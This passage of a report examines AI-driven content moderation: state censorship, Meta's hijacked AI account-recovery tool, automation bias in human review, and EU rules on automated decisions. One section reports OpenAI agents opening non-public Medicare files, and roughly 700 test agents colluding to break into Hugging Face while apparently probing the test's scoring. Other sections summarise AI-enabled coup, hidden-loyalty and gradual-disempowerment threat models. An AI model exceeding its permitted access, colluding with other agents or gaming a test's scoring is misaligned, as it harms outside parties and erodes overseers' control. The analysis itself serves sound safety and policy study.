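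China provides the clearest evidence of a state using AI to control speech. ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025), a report by an Australian think tank, concludes that the Chinese Communist Party uses LLMs and other AI systems to automate censorship, strengthen surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked dataset of 133,000 items in 38 categories, apparently meant to train an LLM to find sensitive content. Nobody has established where the dataset came from, and it can't show how well a finished system works or whether anyone uses one.

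China censored the internet on a vast scale before LLMs existed, using keyword filters and human reviewers, but LLMs may remove some of the practical limits. Global Voices quotes Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, as saying that an LLM trained on such data would make state control of information much more efficient and precise. An LLM may recognise what people mean even when they avoid banned words. Automation also lets a censor examine obscure posts that would never have been worth a reviewer's time.

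The Strategist's *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, an article about the ASPI report, presents China as a warning to democracies about what can happen when commercial incentives and state priorities align. The comparison is limited because independent courts and newspapers in democracies can expose and stop some of these arrangements. But they have to find out about them first, which is harder when the instruction to an AI system is a line of text inside a company.

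The power to set the rules can also shift without any government's involvement. In March 2026, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board expressed concern about LLMs effectively deciding what people may say "without human rights considerations necessarily at their core". They also expected large benefits if Meta's plans worked, including fewer wrongful removals and better explanations to users. They therefore asked companies to explain how they align their models with human rights standards, rather than to stop using the models.

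Switching models, as Meta did from Gemini to Muse Spark, can also change what speech is allowed. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked how LLMs handled social and political topics that it considered to need little or no moderation. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent of the time and its successor GPT-5 only 1.2 per cent. GPT-4.1 most often refused content about US political figures, GPT-5 most often refused content about abortion, and the Chinese model DeepSeek most often flagged topics that are sensitive in China. Moderation also changed over time without any public record. The study mostly measured models declining to answer rather than platforms removing users' posts, but a platform that relies on another company's model could have its moderation change in the same way without deciding to change it.

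This variety offers some protection against monoculture, because a government would have to influence several companies to control them all. The protection is weaker when one company decides what billions of people can post.

### Capture by outsiders

In spring 2026, hackers used Meta's AI-assisted account recovery service to take over other people's Instagram accounts. The service could help users reset their passwords, but it failed to confirm that the person asking for a reset owned the account. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) cites internal Meta documents showing that the attack affected about 34,000 accounts. The hackers got into 20,000 of them and changed the user names of more than 3,500.

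The lower figure matches Meta's notice to the attorney general of Maine, which lists 20,225 hijacked accounts. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), the notice dates the incident to 17 April and Meta's discovery of the flaw to 31 May. The attackers may therefore have had more than six weeks to exploit the flaw, although Isaac and Tan say the attackers found it in May. Accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, were protected.

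The hijacked accounts included the Obama White House's dormant account and that of a senior US Space Force official, where the hackers posted pro-Iran messages during the war with Iran. These posts seem to have done little lasting damage, but a false evacuation order or election result from a trusted account could reach millions of people before anyone corrected it.

Meta says the AI tool worked as intended and that a bug elsewhere in its software caused the failure. Experts who spoke to Reuters for *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* placed more of the blame on how Meta had used AI. "The model was given privileged actions without privileged access controls," said Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift. Both accounts could be true. An ordinary web form with the same missing check might have failed in the same way, so the case is better evidence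 of the danger of granting a powerful permission without a reliable check than of the weaknesses of language models.

Thieves also trick people at help desks, and have long used fake messages and password resets to steal valuable accounts. But someone who fools one clerk usually has to start again with the next, who may be more careful. Anyone who learns of a flaw in a shared AI system can exploit it at any hour until the company fixes it. That one fix then protects everyone, which the company couldn't achieve by correcting one clerk among thousands.

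Ending the automated service would also hurt people. Meta told Isaac and Tan that, because of its support agents, 30 per cent more users in the United States and Canada had recovered hacked accounts in the previous year. After the breach, Meta disabled the affected tool but kept its other AI support products running, according to the internal documents.

A hijacked account can also lead to a second automated failure, a wrongful ban of its owner. Athenia Rodney, who runs the community group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but The Next Web reports that nothing worked until the New York Times intervened. Meta said its older tools issued this ban and the four others the newspaper asked about, so her case can't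 be blamed on its newest models.

### Agents that exceed their authority

An AI system can also go beyond its authority without a hacker directing it. An AI agent receives a goal and a set of tools and chooses its own steps, whereas a classifier only returns a score. If the agent's tools allow more than its owner intended, it may pursue the goal by taking a step that nobody approved.

Two incidents involving OpenAI show that this can happen outside a laboratory's own systems. In one, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In the other, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking abilities in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

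METR, which evaluates AI models, examined the second incident in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack harmed the outside company, but METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked, which had nothing to do with that company.

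AI agents that share a model and can exchange messages don't act independently, and hundreds of them can adopt a plan that one discovers. Safeguards often assume that failures are independent. Under that assumption, if each of 700 agents had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a rule, about half of all tests would produce no violations, and all 700 agents would almost never break the rule together.

The two incidents weaken the assumption that an agent will stay within its task because its owner expects it to. A support agent that can read private messages, change passwords and close accounts could do far more damage by exceeding its authority than one that can only suggest a reply. The incidents don't show that a moderation model is likely to attack other companies, because a test of hacking skills rewards behaviour that most systems have no reason to attempt. Neither incident involved a system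 deciding what people could say or whether they would receive a benefit.

### When nobody is left to refuse

People who want to abuse power usually need help. A general needs soldiers, a president needs officials, and a platform executive who wants to hide reports of a stolen election needs engineers and moderators. These helpers might refuse, delay or warn the public. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could weaken this check by replacing the people whose cooperation coups have always required.

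AI systems with broad authority could help one person or a small group seize power in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve their interests, and the hidden loyalty could then spread as governments and companies adopted the model. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack or develop weapons faster than anyone could respond. These are forecasts about systems more capable and more widely trusted than the ones governments use today, and no AI-enabled coup has taken place.

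The argument also applies to less dramatic abuses, and Meta's rapid move to AI moderation provides some evidence for it. Much of what outsiders know about the move comes from employees who spoke to the Financial Times and the Guardian. Replacing moderators with AI models leaves fewer people who could tell journalists about a troubling policy, and the models do not take over that role.

Human refusal is an unreliable safeguard, however. Robodebt ran for more than four years in a department staffed by people, and many soldiers and officials throughout history have carried out terrible orders. Developers could train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, and such systems might refuse more reliably than a frightened junior officer. Davidson and colleagues themselves want developers to build in this kind of refusal.

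Whoever controls a model's training and instructions can change what it refuses to do. A leader facing 1,000 reluctant officers has to persuade, threaten or replace each of them, but he may only need access to the original model to change 1,000 copies of it. Trained refusal could therefore protect well against ordinary users but poorly against the people in charge. This weakness matters most for orders to use lethal force, including nuclear weapons, because a refusal may be the last chance to stop an attack.

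Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if nobody plans a coup and no AI system seeks power. They reason that governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and companies need workers and customers. Each organisation has good reasons to replace some of its people with AI, especially if its competitors are doing so. As AI replaces more people, institutions depend less on people and have less reason to serve them.

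The changes in different areas could then reinforce each other. A company that earns more from AI and employs fewer people can spend more on lobbying, which can lead to laws that favour further automation. Voters could try to reverse this, but they would have less economic power to back their demands, and AI systems might write or select much of the news that shapes their opinions. Every step could be legal and sensible on its own, so there might never be an obvious moment to object.

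Meta's recent decisions resemble an early step in this process. After announcing that AI would handle more enforcement and appeals, Meta laid off thousands of employees, including some who did that work, according to The Next Web. If AI handled 90 per cent of review requests for some type of content, as Meta plans, and then had to be switched off, the remaining reviewers would face ten times their usual workload. They would also have lost their former colleagues' knowledge of difficult cases. Meta could recover by hiring and training new reviewers, but this would be slow and expensive.

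That possibility of repair is also the main weakness of the larger argument. People have automated most farm work without losing control of their governments, and they could use AI to watch officials, organise campaigns and understand legislation. Countries that rely on oil revenue are a rough comparison, since their governments depend less on taxes from ordinary workers. Some of them largely ignore their citizens, but Norway remains a healthy democracy. Strong institutions may therefore preserve people's influence after their labour has lost much of its value. No past case can show whether they would do so if AI replaced most human work, including the work of running those institutions.

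### How much of the danger is new?

Platforms concentrated power over speech long before they used LLMs. Thousands of human moderators followed Facebook's rules, so a bad rule could already affect people all over the world. Moderators could also be bribed, threatened or prejudiced. A fair assessment should count only the danger that automation adds. Much of that danger comes from removing the delays and disagreements that used to come between an instruction and its effect, though those delays also held up good instructions, such as an urgent change to stop the spread of a bomb threat.

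Automated decisions are also easier to inspect, at least in principle. A company can test a new prompt on a million old posts before using it, compare the results for different dialects, and record the exact instructions behind each decision. Managers can't reconstruct a human moderator's past reasoning as exactly. An auditor with independent access to these records might detect political interference that would have stayed hidden in a large human workforce.

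This advantage depends on companies keeping good records and letting outsiders examine them. Platforms fill in the EU's database inconsistently, so outsiders can learn little from it, and Meta has not published the tests behind its claims of accuracy. Even a company with complete access to its own systems can miss a problem, as Meta did when hackers used its recovery service.

No moderation system is known to have caused a catastrophe on the scale that the most worried writers describe, which is evidence that automating a platform's decisions does not always lead quickly to disaster. But most of this evidence comes from narrower systems that worked alongside large human teams, and Meta began testing LLMs trained on its rulebook only in 2025. If using LLMs this way carried a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, there would still be about a 90 per cent chance of seeing none in the first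 two years.

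## Does human review correct the machine's mistakes?

Human reviewers correct some of a machine's mistakes, miss others, and overturn some decisions that were right. They often do worse than the people who rely on them expect. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubts.

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning. For example, a moderator might scroll past a death threat that the software had not highlighted. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong instruction despite evidence against it, as when a moderator confirms the software's ban over a post that plainly breaks no rule.

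### Experiments in the cockpit

The psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues published a classic experiment on automation bias in 1999. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the experiment was the first to directly compare how people perform cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help.

Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers told this group that the gauges and map were always right but the aid was not always right.

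The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 per cent of them. The aided students also followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, although their instruments showed that the instructions were wrong.

The students did this even though they thought the aid could miss events. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, records that they estimated it announced about 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds.

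Even so, the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But the aid itself was right on 88, so the aided students did barely better than the aid alone, and the difference could easily be chance. Without automation bias, they would have handled the aid's 12 mistakes as well as the unaided students handled the same events, and would have scored about 95.

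Skitka then tested some obvious remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person did not reduce either kind of error, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction or telling students during training that they must check every one. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6 but made no difference to omissions. An organisation that responds to a scandal by adding a second signature or a warning label may therefore gain little.

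Professional pilots have far more training than students, but they also trusted false warnings. In simulated flights, researchers programmed the warning system to report an engine fire that the other instruments did not show. They had reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, then wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

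*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that pilots sometimes "remembered" seeing signs that had not been there. Pilots who felt personally accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. But when the experimenters made pilots accountable, performance did not change significantly. Careful pilots may just tend to feel responsible, in which case threatening careless reviewers with blame won't improve their work.

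### Courts, police and language models

Reviewers can also fail by overruling a machine too often or in the wrong cases. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes research that Green and Chen published in 2019 on how people use algorithmic predictions such as risk scores. An algorithm's advice could make people's predictions more accurate, but people were poor at judging whether a given piece of advice was accurate, and they were usually wrong to depart from it. They also showed racial bias in how they used the advice. In later experiments with simulated pretrial decisions, seeing a risk score led people to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations.

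Similarly, real judges in several parts of the United States have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number in jail. They have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Overrides like these could undo much of the benefit projected in the New York bail simulation.

London police made the opposite mistake with live facial recognition, judging the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. An instruction to be more sceptical might help those officers but lead a judge to override even more good advice.

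LLMs may make automation bias worse because they write well even when they are wrong. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that people tend to believe text that is easy to read, and that explanations have often failed to reduce automation bias. Some of the studies Green reviews found that explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, in one case even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. A fluent explanation of an LLM's verdict on a post may therefore discourage a moderator from checking the verdict.

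There is still little direct evidence on how people supervise such systems at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or offers only concepts and arguments. It is therefore uncertain how strong automation bias is among moderators who check an LLM's verdicts. They might do better than Skitka's students because they know the subject and don't have to operate a joystick at the same time, or worse because they do the job all day.

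The best counterexample in Green's review comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screening tool helps staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. An evaluation found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors, presumably because they knew things about each family that it didn't take into account.

### When review adds as many errors as it removes

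Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. A reviewer checks every case, corrects 40 per cent of the errors, and wrongly overturns 2 per cent of the correct decisions. She fixes 20 of the 50 errors but introduces 19 new ones among the 950 correct decisions. That leaves 49 errors, so her review reduces the error rate from 5 per cent to 4.9 per cent.

Her manager would see that she had overturned 39 decisions and might conclude that she was exercising real judgement, but almost half of those changes made things worse. The general formula is:

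final error rate = system's error rate × (1 − share of errors caught) + (1 − system's error rate) × share of correct decisions overturned

The next table applies it to the same reviewer checking 1,000 decisions by systems of different quality.

| System's error rate | Errors fixed | Correct decisions spoiled | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 13.6% |
| 5% | 20 | 19 | 4.9% |
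| 2% | 8 | 20 | 3.2% |

The reviewer reduces the number of errors when the system makes many, but she adds more than she fixes when it makes few. If Meta's models make fewer mistakes than its reviewers, having reviewers check every model decision could make moderation worse. But this calculation counts all errors equally. If the 20 errors she fixes are wrongful permanent bans and the 19 she adds are spam posts left online, her review is well worth having.

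Her results also depend on how much time she has for each case. An eight-hour shift with 1,000 cases leaves about 29 seconds for each, including the time it takes to open the case and record a decision. In that time she can recognise an advertisement for fake watches, but she can rarely understand a sarcastic post in the middle of an argument. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds the reviewers' capacity. The same problem affects officers who must rapidly approve military targets.

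The same reviewer could achieve much more by checking only the cases in which the system is least certain. Suppose 200 such cases contain 40 of the 50 errors. She now has 144 seconds for each case. If the extra time lets her catch 70 per cent of the errors she sees, and she still spoils 2 per cent of the correct decisions, she fixes 28 errors and introduces about 3 new ones. This leaves about 25 errors, half the original number. However, she never sees the other 10 errors, which the system made with confidence.

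### The case against relying on a human in the loop

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule the algorithm, and the most demanding require "meaningful" oversight, which none of them defines. He argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies requires. Officials can comply with a rule against fully automated decisions by rubber-stamping what the algorithm decides, and officials with discretion often use it badly.

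Green also argues that these policies make flawed systems seem acceptable. People who would object to a faulty algorithm deciding alone may accept it once an official is nominally in charge. His example is *State v. Loomis*. In that 2016 case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk assessment called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the COMPAS score.

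Green considers this reasoning circular. Judges have no reason to use a score that must not change any sentence, and a score can't improve sentencing without changing some sentences. He argues that the court should have examined whether the tool was good enough to use. More generally, he advises officials to improve or stop using any algorithm they trust only when people frequently overrule it.

Human review also affects who gets the blame when a system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analyses several high-profile accidents involving complex automated systems and the media coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, by leaving the nearest human operator with the moral and legal responsibility when it fails.

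Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a plainly incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who called their work sloppy. Yet the chief had already admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but he puts more of the responsibility on the leaders who bought and deployed the system. The reviewer with 29 seconds per case is in a similar position, because her name is on each decision but someone else set her workload.

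These arguments justify distrust of human review, but they don't show that removing it would be better. The Allegheny staff caught many errors. Michigan's experience with fraud accusations also suggests that imperfect human review may be better than none. A state review of fraud findings by Michigan's MiDAS system reported a much higher error rate than a later review, which apparently covered many findings that staff had some part in. The two reviews covered different cases, so this comparison is only suggestive.

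Even if oversight rules legitimise bad systems, an agency without such rules might keep its faulty algorithm and run it without human oversight, as Michigan did. Green rejects that outcome as well. He wants agencies to justify each algorithm publicly before adopting it and to provide evidence that any human oversight they propose works. He also points out that even perfect oversight cannot fix a system whose purpose is unjust. Accurate facial recognition, for example, would make abusive surveillance more effective.

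The remaining disagreement is largely about the burden of proof. Supporters of oversight rules treat human review as a safeguard unless someone shows that it fails, but Green would first require tests showing that it works. Green's position seems stronger for decisions about income or liberty, because people who lose their benefits or go to jail cannot test the safeguard themselves.

### How good reviewers can hide a bad system

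Good reviewers can create a different problem by hiding how often the system itself is wrong, which Azevedo (2026) calls masking in *Minimal Oversight*. In his example, a system gets two thirds of its cases right and reviewers correct 70 per cent of its errors, so 90 per cent of the final results are right. An owner who looks only at those results will overestimate the system's accuracy by 35 per cent (90 ÷ 66.7 = 1.35). If the owner then removes the reviewers because the system seems not to need them, a third of its decisions will be wrong.

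Reviewers' corrections can also hide a decline in the system's accuracy. Suppose it falls from 90 to 80 per cent because scammers have changed their tactics. If reviewers still catch 70 per cent of the system's errors, the accuracy of the final results falls from 97 to 94 per cent, which the owner could mistake for a temporary dip. If reviewers work harder and catch 85 per cent, final accuracy stays at 97 per cent, and the owner can't tell from the results that the system now makes twice as many mistakes.

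Azevedo proposes recording the system's decisions before anyone corrects them and basing its authority only on that record. His evidence comes from mathematics and simulations, so it doesn't show how often masking happens in real organisations. Many owners could also reply that they already count how often reviewers overrule the system, which should reveal a decline.

The number of errors that reviewers correct is useful to know, but it can mislead. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and reviewers catch 40 per cent of them, or 20. Later it makes 100 errors, and the reviewers, now tired, catch only 20 per cent, which is also 20. The number of corrections is the same, but uncorrected errors have risen from 30 to 80. A fall in corrections can mean either that the system has improved or that reviewers have become less attentive.

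*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a breakdown in human review called oversight saturation. Repeated requests for approval tire reviewers until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skills they need to judge the system. This can begin long before any visible failure.

### Conditions under which review works

Reviewers first need enough time, so an organisation must send them only as many cases as they can properly examine. In Azevedo's model, if a system is right in 55 per cent of cases and reviewers catch 65 per cent of the errors in the cases they check, they must check at least 85 per cent of all cases to raise overall accuracy to 80 per cent. An organisation that can predict where the errors are could check fewer. Otherwise it has to hire more reviewers, improve the system, or give the system fewer decisions.

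Reviewers also need information that does not come from the machine. In the earlier example, a man posted a still from a recruitment video to warn people about what had happened to his cousin. A reviewer who sees only the image and a score of 0.88 will probably agree with the classifier, but one who also sees the caption and the man's earlier posts has a chance to notice the mistake.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes anchoring bias, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Green reports that asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the system's can improve the combined result. This takes longer than approving a suggestion, so a busy platform might reserve it for permanent bans and a random sample of other cases.

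Reviewers must also have the authority to overrule the system without being punished. An employee who risks discipline for departing from an algorithm's estimate, as naviHealth's staff allegedly did, may have formal authority but can't freely use it. But Green's evidence on judges shows that authority does not guarantee good decisions. The organisation should therefore record each override, check whether it was correct, and look for differences in how reviewers treat different groups.

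The organisation has to test the reviewers as well as the machine. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for using AI agents in drug development and clinical trials, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and ways of failing need direct evaluation. One way to test reviewers is to mix cases with known answers into their normal queue. Cases the machine got wrong show how many of its errors reviewers catch, and cases it got right show how many correct decisions they overturn.

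Testing reviewers with planted errors requires a reasonable number of cases. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 30 and 50 per cent, but if they catch 8 of 20, it could be anywhere from about 20 to 60 per cent. As with audits of a platform's precision, people who don't share the reviewers' misreadings of the rules also have to decide the correct answers.

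### Appeals as a second human check

An appeal can bring in information that neither the machine nor the first reviewer had. For example, the owner of a hacked account can explain that someone else posted the offending material. However, an appeal starts only after the person has been penalized, and only if they know how to challenge the penalty.

Suppose a platform wrongly bans 1,000 people, 300 of them appeal, and reviewers restore 60 per cent of those accounts, or 180. Perfect reviewers would restore all 300, but the existing reviewers would restore 360 if 600 people appealed. Making appeals easier to find and use can therefore help more people than improving the reviewers' accuracy.

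On 4 June 2026, the Oversight Board decided its first case about the permanent closure of an account. It upheld Meta's ban on the Instagram user who had posted a bullseye over a journalist's face, but raised due process concerns about how Meta disables accounts in general. When the journalist's contacts first passed on her complaint, Meta's staff removed a post that insulted her but left the two threats online. Only a second review identified them. The Board suggested that a lack of specific guidance for reviewers might explain such failures.

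The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms, mostly from people who had lost accounts. Many said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others said they had been unable to appeal, or that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. Some had opened new accounts to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes access to support agents, and still got no meaningful help. Meta then closed some of these accounts because it forbids banned users from opening new ones.

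The comments cannot show how often appeals fail, and the Board itself called many of these experiences anecdotal. But it drew from them the principle that an appeal is not effective if the same automated process considers the same information again, which holds however common the experiences are. The Board wants users to be able to explain in writing why a decision was wrong, and companies to prioritise human review in borderline cases. This matters most when a single violation leads to a permanent ban.

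Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations to Meta. Its charter also prevents it from hearing users' appeals over lost accounts. According to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, the Board plans to accept more cases about disabled accounts, which would give it a better chance of changing Meta's practice.

Meta said in March 2026 that people would keep a key role in decisions such as appeals over disabled accounts. According to The Next Web, it also said it would give AI more power to handle appeals. Many users believe no person ever looked at theirs. In the same month, Meta accused Camille Hanson and her husband, who run an English-teaching business from Portugal, of breaking its rules on fraud and deception. It flagged their Facebook and Instagram accounts, which had nearly a million followers, for deletion.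 Meta rejected her appeal a week after she made it and told her she could not request another review. The Next Web, which relays the New York Times' reporting, describes the rejection as automated. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

Meta's statement does not rule these accounts out, because people can play a key role in appeals without deciding every one. They might take only the hardest cases or check a sample of the software's decisions. A refusal after a week could come from a person or a program, and an employee might have approved Hanson's refusal at a glance, along with many others. But nobody can examine an account's history within moments. If software alone refused Hanson's appeal, she had no other chance to reach a person, because Meta had ruled out another review.

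When the New York Times asked Meta about five banned accounts, the company replied that its older tools had issued the bans on all five. That reply addresses how the original decisions were made, not who handled the appeals. Appeals exist to catch a tool's mistakes, whether the tool is old or new.

Even a successful appeal may not last. Meta restored one influencer's account, banned him again days later over copyright, and then reinstated him once more. The Oversight Board wants platforms to tell banned users what part automation played in the review, and to publish the number of bans by rule, region and language. The figures it wants published do not include the share of appeals that a person decided, which would show how large a role people play.

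## What does the law require when a machine decides?

EU law lets platforms remove posts automatically, but users have a right to be told why and to file a complaint that software alone cannot decide. EU law is stricter about automated decisions that seriously affect a person's life, such as refusing a loan. US federal law leaves most of these choices to companies, although California will restrict automated firing from July 2027. Some laws encourage automation by giving platforms so little time to remove certain posts that it is difficult to rely on people alone.

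### One removed post in the EU

The EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, sets out what a platform must do when it restricts a post or an account. Software may make the original decision, and most of the user's protection comes afterwards.

Suppose the man who posted about his cousin lives in France, and a classifier removes his post without anyone looking at it. Article 17 entitles him to a statement of reasons. The platform has to tell him what it restricted, which facts it relied on, which rule the post broke and why the post falls under that rule. It must also say whether software detected the post or made the decision, and how he can challenge the removal. Platforms don't have to give this explanation to people who post deceptive commercial content in bulk, a category that includes much spam.

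If the notice says only that the post broke the rules on dangerous organisations, the man can't tell whether the platform ignored his caption or misread it as praise, which makes it hard to write a useful complaint. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, examined 25 real statements of reasons, one each from 25 platforms, including Reddit, Pinterest and Airbnb. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, and on a stricter reading 24 had none. The only statement that passed on both readings explained that a browser extension had requested two named permissions it did not use. Another platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty".

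None of the 25 statements explained how to challenge the decision, but Brandes took them from the EU's public database, which has no field for that information. The notices that users received may have included it, so the omission doesn't show that the platforms broke the law. The missing explanations are harder to excuse, since the database has a field for them. The sample is small, and 23 of the statements came from a single day. A language model graded the statements and Brandes then checked the grades, but no second person repeated the work.

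The man has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Article 20(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires qualified staff to supervise the decision on his complaint and bars the platform from making it "solely on the basis of automated means". The platform must also give him a reasoned answer and tell him what further options he has.

Article 20(6) doesn't specify how much the staff must do. A platform could have an employee read each complaint, or have an LLM draft a thousand answers and an employee approve them in batches. Batch approval seems to defeat the purpose of the rule, but a platform could argue that a person supervised every decision. The experiments on automation bias suggest that batch approval would catch few mistakes.

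If the man loses again, he can take the dispute to a certified outside body under Article 21. The body normally has 90 days to decide and can charge him at most a nominal fee. If he wins, the platform pays the body's fees and his reasonable expenses. The platform must engage in good faith but does not have to follow the decision, so he may still have to go to court to get his post back. The process also depends on the platform handing over the disputed content, which Appeals Centre Europe rarely received in cases about suspended accounts.

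The DSA exempts small companies from its rules on complaints and out-of-court settlement. On large platforms, though, it would have helped someone like Jasmine Ault, who reached only a chatbot. According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, services should tell users when they are talking to a chatbot and let them choose a means of contact that isn't fully automated.

The European Commission enforces the DSA against the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. In October 2025, it reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram had broken the rules on complaints, because users apparently could not explain their appeals or attach evidence. Meta disagreed. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned paid blue checkmarks, the site's advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not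 appeals or statements of reasons.

### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies to many kinds of automated decisions, from lending to account bans. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

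A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

An obvious way around Article 22 is to have software produce a score and someone else act on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. The case was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

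A woman known as OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

The CJEU considered the three conditions in Article 22 and held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA met the condition on automation because it produced the score by automated profiling. The score also affected OQ significantly because, on the German court's findings, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

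The court's main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap. SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and so owed OQ no explanation of an automated decision. The bank had made a decision, but it couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. It left the German court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

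In a 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU strengthened the right to an explanation. The company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the person's data, and a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's.

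Article 22 could cover some moderation decisions. Losing a channel that provides their income might affect someone as much as being refused a loan, though losing one post rarely would. The platform would probably argue that it needs automated bans to perform its contract with users. Even if a court accepted that, the user would have a right to human intervention.

The SCHUFA judgment might also help a user whose ban a human reviewer had approved. Suppose a classifier sends reviewers 1,000 accounts with high scores, and they ban 990 of them. The user could plausibly argue that the reviewers drew so strongly on the score that the score was the decision, but the judgment doesn't settle this. The reviewers may have agreed so often because they checked carefully and the classifier was accurate. The CJEU was also closing a gap in legal protection that arose because one organisation produced the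 score and another acted on it, and that gap doesn't arise when one platform does both.

Some national courts have tested companies' claims of human review. Uber said its staff had been involved in closing several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that this involvement was more than symbolic, and it treated the dismissals as automated decisions. In 2024, the Amsterdam District Court applied Article 22 to speech, in a case where X had reduced the visibility of an account that Danny Mekić used for his work. The court found that this was an automated decision with significant effects, and that X had also failed to give him the reasons the DSA requires.

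### Attempts to loosen Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. Supporters thought this would clarify the rule and make it easier to follow, while critics thought it would weaken the protection by letting companies automate decisions simply for convenience.

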